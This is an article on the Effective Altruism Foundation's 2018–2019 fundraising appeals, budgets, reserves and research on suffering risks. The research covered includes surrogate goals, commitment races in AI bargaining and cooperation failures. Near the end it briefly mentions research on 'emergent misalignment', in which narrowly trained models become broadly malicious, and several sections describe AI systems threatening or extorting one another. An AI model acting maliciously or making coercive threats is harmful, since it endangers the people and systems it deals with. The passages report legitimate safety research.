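# The Effective Altruism Foundation's year-end reviews and fundraisers, 2018–2019

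## The foundation, its research arm and the year-end appeals

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity that raised money for other charities, organised the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries and researched how to prevent extreme suffering in the far future. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find where money and effort do the most good. EAF had its legal seat in Basel and its main office in Berlin until late 2019, when the headquarters moved to London. Its charter, published on its transparency page, gives its aim as using scientific methods to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. The charter names poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and new technologies, so it covers almost anything an effective altruist might want to do. EAF has been in formal liquidation since 16 December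 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which grew out of its research arm, continues similar work.

Jonas Vollmer, who had degrees in medicine and economics, led EAF during the years of the appeals. Stefan Torges became Co-Executive Director alongside him in 2018. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019) lists the board members in December 2019 as Ruairí Donnelly, Max Daniel, David Althaus, Tobias Baumann and Linh Chi Nguyen. At least three of them (Daniel, Althaus and Baumann) had written or lectured on the extreme suffering that EAF's researchers studied, so the board was supervising a strategy that its own members had helped develop. An academic advisory board, whose members included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, existed from December 2018 to March 2020.

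### Several projects in one office

In late 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) divided its work into three main projects, with 11 to 16 full-time posts in total. "Community" supported local groups, conferences and career advice in the German-speaking countries. "Philanthropy" raised money for other charities. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which dated from 2013, was the largest of the three, with five to nine posts. It did research and advocacy on reducing suffering in the long-term future. A separate project on the suffering of wild animals had its own budget, and EAF handled its finances.

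The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) divided its philanthropy work between fundraising and regranting. Its fundraising project, Raising for Effective Giving (REG), started in 2014 and persuaded professional poker players and online poker companies to give to charities that EAF thought effective. EAF judged REG by counterfactual donations, meaning money that would otherwise have gone to much less effective causes or to none. Regranting helped donors who wanted to support charities abroad. A donor in Germany could not easily deduct a direct gift to an American charity from tax, but could give to EAF and name that charity as the purpose, and EAF would pass the money on. In late 2017 EAF did this free of charge for donors in five countries and more than thirty recipient organisations, and the work took about one full-time post.

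The EAF Fund, a separate pot of money, came last, in November 2018. Its three managers (Vollmer, the FRI researcher Lukas Gloor and Brian Tomasik, who had helped to found FRI) made grants by majority vote to outside researchers and organisations. EAF committed never to spend the fund on its own work. One of the first two grants freed the philosophy student Daniel Kokotajlo from teaching duties so that he could write a dissertation on AI and decision theory. The other paid the research group Rethink Priorities to survey people's beliefs about population ethics.

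All the in-house projects shared an operations team, and many of the staff shared an office, which affected how donors could give. Until 2018 donors could earmark a gift for one project, but EAF warned them that this might change nothing, because if a donor reserved €1,000 for FRI, EAF could move €1,000 of unreserved money from FRI to something else. In late 2018 EAF abolished earmarking, except perhaps for large gifts. A donor who cared only about poker fundraising now had to support the whole organisation, which increasingly focused on research into one kind of risk.

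### S-risks and suffering-focused ethics

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Under an early definition, the suffering had to vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor argued for taking such risks seriously in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay now on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. Their example is space colonisation. Humans, or an AI system with goals that nobody intended, might spread through space and create enormous numbers of suffering beings in the process. EAF thought that most of the victims would probably be digital minds, meaning software that can feel.

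If humanity goes extinct, the people alive at the time die and the good lives that might have followed never happen. In an s-risk scenario, by contrast, the future is full of beings, many of whose lives are worse than not existing. Preventing extinction therefore does not automatically help against s-risks, since survivors or their machines could still create such a future. Kaj Sotala and Gloor argued in the journal *Informatica* in December 2017 that the two dangers are comparable in severity and probability, as the EA Newsletter reported at the time.

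Anyone can worry about s-risks, but people have a special reason to if they hold a suffering-focused ethics, one of a family of moral views that give extra weight to reducing suffering over creating happiness. A reader's question under the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* illustrates how these views differ from others. The reader described a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones, or ten billion happy lives for every unhappy one. They thought this would be a "pretty amazing outcome" and asked whether, in the fund's ethics, human extinction was benign by comparison.

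One of the managers replied that this was not the fund's position, though it was the manager's own. Vollmer, the same manager added, would agree with the reader that the populated future was vastly better. The disagreement would not affect grants, because the fund wanted to avoid anything that some plausible moral views rate as slightly good and others as very bad. So the strong form of the view had a supporter among the people handing out the money, and EAF's own director did not share it. (The numbers came from an explanation of s-risks under which this mostly happy future counted as one. CLR later changed the definition to suffering that is significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway.)

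A person with such views might pay for research on artificial intelligence because of the possible scale of future suffering. Longtermism applied to suffering holds that future beings may vastly outnumber present ones, so most preventable suffering may lie in the future. Only something very powerful could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and EAF saw a significant chance that AI would transform civilisation in the near future. Decisions about how AI systems work might then determine how bad the worst outcomes get.

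EAF's researchers worried most about conflict. A powerful AI system seeking a concession from another that cares about the welfare of sentient beings could threaten to create great numbers of suffering minds, and might do so if bargaining failed. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* classes deliberate harm of this sort as "agential", as opposed to suffering that arises as a by-product of some large project or without anyone's involvement. FRI studied decision theory and bargaining in the hope of making AI systems more likely to cooperate. It also studied "surrogate goals", which are extra goals that matter to nobody, given to an AI system so that an extortionist threatens them instead of the things people care about. It also worked on fail-safe designs, which would do comparatively little harm if the attempt to control an AI system failed.

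### Why December, and what the posts contain

Many charities receive a large part of their income at the end of the year, partly because many countries count a gift towards the donor's taxes for the calendar year in which it is made. GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, reported that it received most of its donations in December. Effective altruist organisations time their appeals for this period. In December 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in California, published its fundraiser on the 1st, the Sentience Institute, which had begun inside EAF, published its own on the 14th, and EAF followed on the 15th. A year later, the EA Newsletter (2018) had a special section on year-end giving and mentioned EAF's fundraiser alongside those of MIRI and the Sentience Institute. EAF was asking a small community for money in the same weeks as the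 other organisations, and in 2017 it planned its reserves to last until "the next giving season".

Vollmer posted all three appeals discussed here on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The plans for 2018 appeared on 15 December 2017. The plans for 2019 followed on 4 December 2018 and the plans for 2020 on 23 December 2019, according to the December listings of the EA Forum (2018) and the EA Forum (2019). The forum shows only Vollmer's account on the plans for 2019, but EAF's own blog published the text under both directors' names, as Torges and Vollmer's *Our plans for 2019*.

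In 2017 EAF published its plan and budget separately from its review of the year. In 2018 and 2019 a single post each year covered plans for the coming year, a review of the past one, mistakes, finances, and advice on who should donate. Publishing one's own mistakes was customary in this community, and *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, also includes a list of them. EAF listed its mistakes under five headings in 2018 and seven in 2019, and both lists included its researchers having finished or published too little. In the 2019 post it also set four "deliberately vague" questions for its staff to answer at the end of 2020, on long-term capacity, research progress, dissemination and organisational health. It modelled these on GiveWell's practice of evaluating itself.

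### Who should give, according to EAF

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened its 2018 appeal by saying that its finances had improved a great deal, and that this was a reason for people "on the fence" about which cause or organisation to support to donate elsewhere that year. It then added that a very small number of donors supplied 80% of its funding and that it wanted more donors. New supporters would therefore make its funding more secure, even in a year when it needed the money less urgently.

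EAF then said it was the best choice for donors who held some form of suffering-focused ethics and wanted to improve the long-term future. It said others might also have reason to give if they thought s-risks got too little attention within effective altruism, given how much could be done about them, or if they were unusually pessimistic about how good the future would be. EAF considered the first reason the better one.

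A footnote in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) helps explain that preference. EAF believed that very good futures were about 100 times as likely as very bad ones. At those odds, a donor who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering has far more at stake in the good futures, unless the bad ones are much larger. An argument based on pessimism would therefore work only for someone much more pessimistic than EAF. An argument based on neglect doesn't require such pessimism, because a small risk that almost nobody studies can still be a good place for the next donation.

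Under the 2018 post, a forum reader who had trouble telling the large research organisations apart asked what EAF did about s-risks that nobody else did. The reply was that only EAF's philosophical focus set it apart, which in practice meant a focus on conflict involving AI systems.

By December 2019 the advice had a stricter form, with two requirements that a donor had to meet together. For the first, any one of three beliefs would do:

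- significant credence in some form of suffering-focused ethics;
- the belief that s-risks are not unlikely compared with very positive futures;
- the belief that work on s-risks is particularly neglected and reasonably tractable.

The second requirement was believing there was a significant chance that EAF's priorities and strategy were sound. EAF gave the example of believing there was at least a 5–10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

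EAF lowered its moral threshold for donors in 2019. The main group of donors in 2018 "subscribed" to a suffering-focused view, but a year later it was enough to think that such a view might well be right. EAF also made its factual threshold explicit. It had based its 2018 recommendations on a significant chance of AI transforming civilisation soon, without giving a number in the appeal. The number it chose for 2019 was low enough that a donor could think transformative AI before 2040 quite improbable and still qualify. The second of the three beliefs is harder to square with EAF's own estimate from the year before, which made the outcome in question a hundred times less likely than a very good future and so, on most readings, unlikely by comparison. A donor who accepted that estimate would have had to qualify through the belief about ethics or the one about neglect.

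EAF sent everyone else to the donor lottery or to EA Funds. In a donor lottery, many people pool their donations, and one of them, drawn at random with odds proportional to their contribution, decides where all the money goes. The winner has a strong incentive to research the choice carefully, and the others don't have to. EA Funds is a platform the Centre for Effective Altruism created in 2017, where donors give to a fund and its managers choose the recipients.

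### Where EAF ranked itself

EAF meant its 2018 recommendations only for donors who already prioritised preventing s-risks over securing the immense value that extinction would destroy. It ranked itself first for these donors, arguing that it was so far the only organisation specifically dedicated to s-risks. EAF had struggled to identify interventions or other organisations that would reliably reduce these risks, so it saw research into what would help, which it was already doing, as the most pressing need. The argument is coherent, but it requires a good deal of trust from donors, because the lack of proven interventions that makes the research valuable also makes it hard to check whether the research is making progress.

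EAF ranked the EAF Fund second to itself as a place to donate. A gift to EAF kept more options open, because EAF could move part of its own budget into the fund, while the fund could never support EAF. Until 29 December 2018, however, a matching scheme doubled gifts to the fund, and EAF thought a doubled gift to the fund probably did more good than an unmatched gift to itself. A year later, the fund held money it had not managed to spend, and EAF advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF instead.

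EAF recommended MIRI to donors who preferred to give to a specific outside organisation rather than a fund. It thought MIRI's theoretical work on how AI systems reason and decide was the approach most likely to produce safeguards against the worst outcomes, and that MIRI could use more additional money than other groups in its field.

EAF ranked other charities below these, calling them less valuable but still a good choice. Some try to get people to take the interests of more kinds of beings seriously, which might one day protect digital minds, though EAF considered technical work on AI a more direct way to do that. Others work on the suffering of wild animals. EAF found it very plausible that this was the largest source of suffering at present, but ranked work on it last because future suffering could be larger and EAF believed it had a significant chance of affecting that. EAF thought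 the best reason to favor the wild-animal charities was the belief that attempts to influence the long-term future are bound to fail. One of the three it listed, Wild-Animal Suffering Research, was an EAF project at the time.

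## From many projects to research on risks of extreme suffering

Wild-Animal Suffering Research was an EAF project until January 2019, when it merged with another small group, Utility Farm, to form the Wild Animal Initiative, which is independent of EAF. The project had a separate budget, which made the split fairly simple. EAF's other projects shared staff and money, so EAF could leave them only by finishing the work or finding someone to take it over.

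### Leaving community work and politics

When the Effective Altruism Foundation planned for 2018, it was supporting 32 local groups in the German-speaking countries and wanted to do more for their most enthusiastic members. It was considering meetings for group leaders, multi-day workshops, paid fellowships, career advice and another conference in Berlin or Zurich. A year later, it was transferring most of its community work to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), to the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), which supported groups internationally, and to the local groups themselves.

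The handover went less smoothly than EAF first thought. In August 2019 it concluded that it should have done more to pass on the national coordination of the German community, and it put some resources back into coordination for the rest of the year. It also continued its career advice, for people interested in s-risks. In 2018 it had held more than 80 coaching sessions and valued the resulting changes in career plans at at least $400,000 in donations to EAF. In 2019 it reported advising 13 potential researchers and professionals, and gave no dollar value.

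EAF completed its Zurich campaign, the "1% initiative", which it had launched in 2016 to call for a share of the city's budget to go to effective development charities. By the end of 2019, the city was raising its development budget from $3 million to $8 million a year, under a rule that tied the allocation to research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness. EAF had guessed in 2017 that the initiative might achieve about as much as a gift of several million to GiveWell's top charities. The extra $5 million a year is about as much money as EAF's poker fundraising raised in a year. But a dollar of city aid does less good than a dollar given to a top charity unless officials apply the new rule strictly.

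### What the fundraising achieved in 2018

EAF decided to maintain Raising for Effective Giving (REG), its poker project, without expanding it. It also continued regranting while it looked for a successor to run it. *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* contains EAF's most detailed impact estimates from these years. The two projects recorded $9,968,506 in donations to other charities, and EAF took credit for 56% of that amount.

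| | REG | Regranting |
|---|---|---|
| Donations recorded | $7,474,296 | $2,494,210 |
| Counterfactual donations | $5,160,435 | $385,609 |
| Expenses | −$68,505 | −$102,758 |
| Opportunity cost of staff | −$150,000 | −$225,000 |
| Net impact | $4,941,930 | $57,851 |

Most of REG's total came from the Double Up Drive, a matching campaign REG helped run in December 2018. The drive raised $5,437,174, half of it from the people who put up the matching money. EAF counted all of the matching money, since the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. It counted much less of the money from donors who responded to the match, because the charities had also advertised the drive and many of these donors would have given anyway. EAF looked into everyone who gave $10,000 or more, and when it knew nothing about a donor, it assumed the match had caused only 10% of the gift. The average was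 15%, which EAF applied to the smaller donors it had no information on. It claimed $3,251,377 from the drive.

So more than half of REG's $5.16 million net impact depends on giving REG full credit for the matching money. EAF conceded that some of the matching donors would probably have found effective altruism without REG. But the conclusion would hold even if REG deserved credit for only half of the matching money, since its net impact would still be about $3.6 million.

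The cost figures are rougher. EAF no longer kept accounts by project, so it estimated joint expenses of $171,263 based on earlier years and on how staff remembered spending their time. It then assigned 40% to REG and 60% to regranting, using a formula based on the number and size of donations. To estimate the opportunity cost, or what the staff could have achieved elsewhere, EAF assumed that a person in a very well-paid job could donate $250,000 a year and multiplied this by the 1.5 full-time posts the two projects used.

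For regranting, the big subtraction comes before any costs. Most of these donors had already decided to give, and EAF only made their gifts deductible. Without the deduction they would have given somewhat less. EAF assumed a price elasticity of −1, meaning roughly that a 10% rise in the price of giving reduces giving by 10%, and derived this formula:

C = A × √(1 − t)

Here A is the amount donated, t is the donor's marginal tax rate and C is what the donor would have given without the deduction. A German donor with a tax rate of 33% who gave $1,000 would have given $819 without the deduction, so EAF credited itself with $181. With rates of 17% for Switzerland, 38% for the Netherlands and zero for other countries, the total credit was 15.5% of the money moved, or roughly $400,000, the figure EAF quoted in its year-end post.

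This formula probably underestimates the effect of regranting. EAF used the donor's whole out-of-pocket spending as the "price", whereas economists normally use the cost of each dollar given, which is 67 cents for the German donor. With that price and the same elasticity, the donor spends $670 of their own money either way, which yields a $1,000 donation with the deduction and $670 without it, so regranting adds $330. Across the three countries, this would raise the counterfactual total to roughly $700,000 and the net impact to more than $350,000. EAF's estimate is also too low because it left out donors who would have switched to a less effective charity that was deductible at home. EAF had said it was not very confident in the method and asked for feedback.

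The costs could instead lower the estimate. If regranting still took about one full-time post, as in late 2017, it used two thirds of the joint costs, and EAF's formula gives a net impact of only about $21,000. The $57,851 figure depends too heavily on these assumptions to show whether regranting was worthwhile, but under any of them REG achieved far more.

### Why EAF put research first

REG raised about $75 for each dollar of direct expenses. About 34% of the total, or $1.75 million, went to longtermist charities, although EAF had expected about 15% when it wrote its plans for 2019. Leaving REG at its current size may seem strange given these results.

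But $75 is an average, and an extra dollar spent would have raised much less. EAF had found by 2017 that more work in the poker world no longer raised much more money. Attempts to copy the model in fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate giving and finance had failed. In 2018 the staff put considerably less effort into REG, and the counterfactual donations from the two fundraising projects still rose by 21%. EAF attributed REG's result mainly to its work in earlier years.

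The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had hoped to grow through wealthy individuals instead. That year it spent about 100 hours on possible donors in the blockchain community and another 100 on German philanthropists, but neither effort brought in a major donation. The reasons it gave for stopping apply to fundraising more generally. It said that money had become less of a bottleneck for effective altruism, and for EAF in particular, and that s-risks were hard to raise money for outside the movement. Research on worst-case risks from AI was more neglected, and EAF thought it was comparatively good at it. It also judged its old fundraising approach ill-suited to paying for the individual scholars and little-known research groups it now most wanted to fund.

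This is a good case against expanding REG. It is weaker as a comparison between REG and research, because EAF never estimated what a year of its research was worth. In practice, EAF hardly had to choose between them, since REG took up about 0.6 of a full-time post by EAF's own breakdown of staff time.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are one of the more concrete proposals from EAF's research on conflict between AI systems. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Before this happens, Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

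Suppose Bob ends up carrying out one threat in ten. With the surrogate goal, he makes a pointless ball of platinum in those cases instead of killing Alice. Alice is just as likely to hand over her money as before, so the surrogate goal does nothing to prevent extortion. It is meant to make threats harmless when they are carried out.

People can't easily change what they care about, but the designers of an AI system might be able to choose its goals. Getting the details right is difficult:

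- The surrogate must not distort ordinary behaviour, which is why Baumann picks something that never occurs naturally.
- Bob must not be able to hit both goals at once. "Prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate for Alice, because a death threat covers it.
- Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Once she does, she has a reason to keep it secret, so she should announce the change before making it.
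- Threatening the sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threatening her life. If it is much easier, Alice invites more extortion. If it is much harder, Bob may punish her for the change, and he would aim the punishment at her original goals.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because the price of platinum changes and different threateners have different means. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't fully know how attractive one threat is compared with the other. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different objection, that the new goals are unstable because Alice now truly dreads the sphere and so has a reason to protect her new goal with yet another surrogate. Baumann replies that she could commit to not changing her goals again, but admits that it is unclear how to build such a commitment.

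### Commitment races and the Evidentialist's Wager

A surrogate goal limits the damage once bargaining has failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dissertation the EAF Fund was supporting, looked at why intelligent agents might let bargaining fail. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the victim to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. So each agent wants to commit as early as possible, before it has thought much, and if both commit without knowing that the other has, they crash.

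In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying severely. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable rules for dividing things fairly, but they can give different results. Suppose two parties are sharing 100 units and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each party 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 67 and the second 33. If the first party follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 67, while the second follows Nash and demands 50, each regards the other as a bully, and their earlier commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

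One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system can bind itself by changing its code, that others may be able to verify the change, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less than it restrains people. Another objection is that any sensible agent would see the disaster coming, but agents are under pressure to commit before working such things out. Kokotajlo was not certain in 2019 that the problem was big, but in a note from September 2020 ranked it among the most important things to think about.

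*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, addresses the more abstract question of how an altruist should act when unsure what makes a decision rational. In its main example, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change the contents and taking box A as well saves one more life. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only box B, because people who do so nearly always find ten doses.

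The argument then adds that a very large universe probably contains many people who think like you and face similar choices, so your decision is evidence about theirs. On the evidential theory, about nine lives are at stake for each of these people, while on the causal theory only one life is at stake in total, because you have no influence on the others. Even if you are 99% confident in the causal theory, a dozen such people are enough for taking one box to have the larger expected gain, assuming a perfect predictor and perfectly matching choices.

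That calculation assumes that one should hedge between theories of rationality as one would between ordinary possibilities, and that the two theories' values can be measured on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues defend both assumptions without claiming to settle the matter, and an infinite universe creates further problems for the argument. EAF cared about the topic because advanced AI systems might take account of one another's decisions without any contact, by reasoning alike. EAF had only a partial share in the work. One of the five co-authors, Caspar Oesterheld, had worked at FRI until 2018, and another, Johannes Treutlein, had first explored the main idea in a blog post that year. The paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2021.

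### The research agenda

In 2019 EAF hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, to work part-time. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) brought much of this work into one research programme on "cooperation failures", meaning potentially catastrophic waste in dealings between actors that have transformative AI. These failures include war, coercion and lasting situations in which everyone would gain from cooperating but nobody does. The programme does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own, because humans with narrow but powerful AI tools could also fail to cooperate in these ways.

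Clifton starts by asking why rational states ever fight, given that fighting destroys things both sides could have shared. This is a classic question in international relations, and the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations: states can't trust each other to keep an agreement, they have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it, or they are fighting over something indivisible. Clifton argues that indivisibility matters least. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, each would lose 20 by fighting whoever wins, and the first has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If both trust a simulation of the war, they can let one run of it decide who gets the land, which raises their expected gains to 60 and 40.

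That leaves credibility and private information, both of which the agenda covers at length. One question is whether AI systems that can read each other's code could make promises that states cannot. Other parts deal with AI governance, today's machine-learning systems, human overseers and the foundations of decision theory. EAF described its list of topics as a menu for researchers and expected to cover only a small part of it. It also named subjects it considered very important but that didn't fit the agenda, such as malevolent people and rights for digital minds.

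### The plans for 2019 and the results

EAF admitted in 2018 that it should already have published an agenda. It promised one for 2019 and published it around the turn of the year. It also held three workshops in 2019 instead of the one it had planned. Junior researchers met for two days in Berlin in March, and a mixed group met for three days near London in November. The most ambitious workshop took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, with 21 researchers from organizations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and thought the event was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. People who choose to attend a workshop tend to rate it generously, so a later result may be better evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in 2020 that Adrian Hutter of Google had written a paper on games between transparent opponents after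 conversations at one of the 2019 workshops.

Written work was the weak point. EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers to workshop participants and was happy with the drafts, but it fell short of its goals for finished texts, even counting those meant only for peers. This matters a lot to outsiders because they can't check the internal drafts.

Hiring also went badly. EAF wanted a research analyst for grantmaking and an operations analyst, and made two offers. One candidate declined, and the other accepted but did not work out in the first few months. The grantmaking vacancy was partly why money piled up in the EAF Fund. In hindsight, EAF thought it should have hired even more slowly and understood the roles better first.

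In 2018 EAF said it had changed its strategy too slowly and planned too little, so that staff worked on the wrong things. It also said it had neglected diversity and professional development and put its operations staff under too much pressure. In 2019 it said it had failed to foresee how the new strategy would change everyone's daily work, and that it still had no reliable routine for annual planning. It also regretted consulting too few people about its guidelines for writing on s-risks. Nearly all of these frank admissions concern management. In both years, EAF listed no research ideas that had turned out to be wrong and did not question whether s-risks were the right priority.

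### London and a new name

In late 2018 EAF doubted that it could offer researchers a good environment and planned to be a network supporting people who worked elsewhere. A year later it wanted its own research group. It had studied what made past research groups unusually productive and concluded that it lacked research leadership and that its researchers should work closer together. In late 2019 it moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six, to attract and keep staff and to be near other researchers in London and Oxford. Some supporters disliked the decision and thought EAF had not considered it carefully. EAF attributed this to how it had communicated the move, and spent time explaining its reasons.

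EAF's name no longer fitted because it had been chosen for coordinating a German-speaking community that EAF had now handed over, and people in Britain could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced the new name on 6 March 2020 and called the Foundational Research Institute's name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. "Institute" is also a protected term in the UK. The team collected more than 600 ideas and chose a name without the word "suffering", because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. They put the word in the tagline and mission statement instead. The legal entities kept the name EAF.

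CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Vollmer had left in June 2020 and is now an adviser, while Torges and Clifton sit on the board of trustees, according to CLR's *Team* page. Tristan Cook, a former CLR researcher, runs the organisation. Much of its research now consists of experiments on language models. Its researchers contributed to the discovery of "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) narrows this work to malevolent personas. CLR's other agenda, which developed from surrogate goals, deals with "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave no party worse off than it would have been. CLR has very few people for this agenda, and in August 2026 it scheduled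 a four-week online course, partly to find researchers to hire.

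## Budgets, reserves and fundraising targets

EAF had a budget of roughly a million dollars a year in this period, and its December appeals were mostly to fund its reserves. It set its 2018 budget in Swiss francs and the accompanying appeal in euros, then switched to dollars.

| | Plan for 2018 | Plan for 2019 | Plan for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | CHF 953,679 | $925,000 | $994,000 |
| Full-time posts | 14–19 | 12 | 7.4 |
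| Reserves | CHF 882,065 | $1,400,000 | $1,305,000 |
| Months covered, according to EAF | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| Funding gap | CHF 510,000 | $400,000 | $185,000 |
| Fundraising target | €300,000 | $400,000 | $185,000 |
| Higher target | €800,000 more | none | $700,000 |

The figures for 2018 still include Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which ran its own appeal. It had a budget of CHF 137,257, almost no reserves and a funding gap of CHF 160,000. The gap for the remaining projects was CHF 350,000, or about €300,000 at the time, and this became the minimum target. The Effective Altruism Foundation also set a growth target of another €800,000, more than a year's budget for all those projects, to fund activities it expected to identify during 2018.

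### How EAF worked out its targets

EAF started from how long it wanted its savings to last:

room for more funding = (target months ÷ 12 × annual budget) − reserves

For 2020, 18 months of spending comes to $1,491,000. EAF had $1,305,000, so it was $186,000 short, and it asked for $185,000. For 24 months it would have needed $1,988,000, which is $683,000 more than it had and close to the stretch goal of $700,000. The 2019 figures match less closely. Two years of spending at $925,000 a year is $1,850,000, which is $450,000 more than the $1.4 million in reserves, but EAF asked for $400,000. Rounding could explain the difference if the reserves were closer to $1.45 million.

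The same calculation, with an 18-month goal, reproduces the funding gaps for EAF's three main projects in the plan for 2018. FRI, the research arm, had the largest budget but the smallest gap, CHF 60,000, because it already had enough money for 16 months. The community and philanthropy projects each had enough for 11 months and were short by CHF 160,000 and CHF 130,000 respectively.

EAF aimed for 18 months of reserves in 2017, while noting that many effective altruist organisations used 24. It aimed for 24 months in 2018, and for 18 again in 2019, with 24 as the stretch goal. The fall in its fundraising target from $400,000 to $185,000 is therefore misleading, because it makes EAF look less in need of donations when its finances had become somewhat weaker. Between December 2018 and December 2019, its funding gap grew from about $450,000 to $683,000 by the 24-month standard, and from zero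 to $186,000 by the 18-month standard.

### What an extra donation would have paid for

A target like this measures savings, so donors can't tell from it what would happen if the appeal failed. In 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation named three uses for additional money: more grantmaking capacity, a larger research team and operational help for independent researchers. It didn't say how much any of them would cost. It already had $1.4 million, and could have carried out its whole plan for 2019 without raising more money.

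The formula also raises the target whenever costs rise. Each dollar added to the annual budget adds $1.50 to the room for more funding with an 18-month goal and $2 with a 24-month goal, whether it pays for a more expensive office or a new researcher.

Under its investment policy of December 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation kept 9 to 12 months of expenses in cash and invested the rest in global stock index funds, with a horizon of at least two years. Based on the 2020 budget, that meant holding $746,000 to $994,000 in cash and the remaining $311,000 to $559,000 in shares. A fall of a third in share prices would have cost the foundation one or two months of spending. That risk is tolerable, but at the margin, a gift in December 2019 went into an investment portfolio that might pay for research some years later.

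EAF still had decent reasons to want a large reserve. It said in 2017 that a larger one would let it spend less time on fundraising and financial planning and act on unexpected opportunities. The best reason was that EAF depended on a few donors for 80% of its funding, so it could face a large shortfall if one of them changed their mind.

If EAF's normal income matched its 2019 budget, losing all of the big donors and no others would cut that income by $740,000 a year. A reserve of $1.4 million would cover the loss for almost 23 months, giving EAF time to find new donors or shrink in an orderly way. Another $400,000 would have added about six months, which would have been useful, but much less so than the first year of cover.

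### Fewer staff at a higher cost each

EAF's planned budget rose by 7% from 2019 to 2020, while the number of posts fell from 12 to 7.4, so the planned cost per post rose from about $77,000 to about $134,000. EAF attributed this increase to the loss of its free office space and to the much higher cost of living in London than in Berlin, where it had shared premises with the Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a large German foundation.

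The accounts support part of this. Rent, energy, cleaning and maintenance cost about CHF 46,000 in 2019 and CHF 136,000 in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Profit and Loss* for 2020. Divided among 7.4 posts, the increase is around CHF 12,000 each, or about a fifth of the $57,000 to be explained. Pay must account for a good share of the rest. Wages, wage taxes and social insurance rose from about CHF 419,000 to CHF 670,000, but higher salaries explain only some of that rise because CLR also hired several people that year.

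The comparison also makes the earlier plan look better than it was. The 12 posts for 2019 included people EAF hoped to hire, but hiring went badly and it ended the year with a team of six. Costs such as legal advice, software and workshops don't fall in proportion to team size, so EAF's all-in cost per employee in 2019 was probably higher than $77,000.

### Planned and actual spending

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) told an outside reviewer who compares AI safety organisations each December that it had spent $836,622 in 2018. This was very close to the CHF 816,422 (about $830,000) it had budgeted for everything except the wild-animal project. About a fifth of the spending went on raising money for other charities and passing it on, judging by EAF's estimate of the two projects' joint costs.

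EAF reported spending $1,125,000 in 2019, which was 22% over budget. A year later CLR put that year's spending at about $1.4 million, which would be 51% over budget, and cited exchange rates and unexpected costs, especially travel and the move to Britain.

The published accounts for 2019 suggest that much of the difference comes from what is counted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Profit and Loss* for that year records expenses of CHF 1,296,469 (a franc was then worth about a dollar). This includes CHF 276,928 in grants and scholarships to other people, which the operating budget probably did not cover. Without them, spending was CHF 1,019,541, about a tenth more than planned. Travel and accommodation came to CHF 176,000, a large amount for a small organisation, but EAF held three research workshops and moved its headquarters that year.

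These accounts cover only the research project within the Swiss foundation. EAF also had sister charities in Germany and the United States, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) lists among its affiliates. Their direct spending may account for some of the gap between $1.3 million and $1.4 million. For 2018, the project has no separate statement to compare with the reported total, because its finances are part of a larger unit called "EAF core" (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Transparency*).

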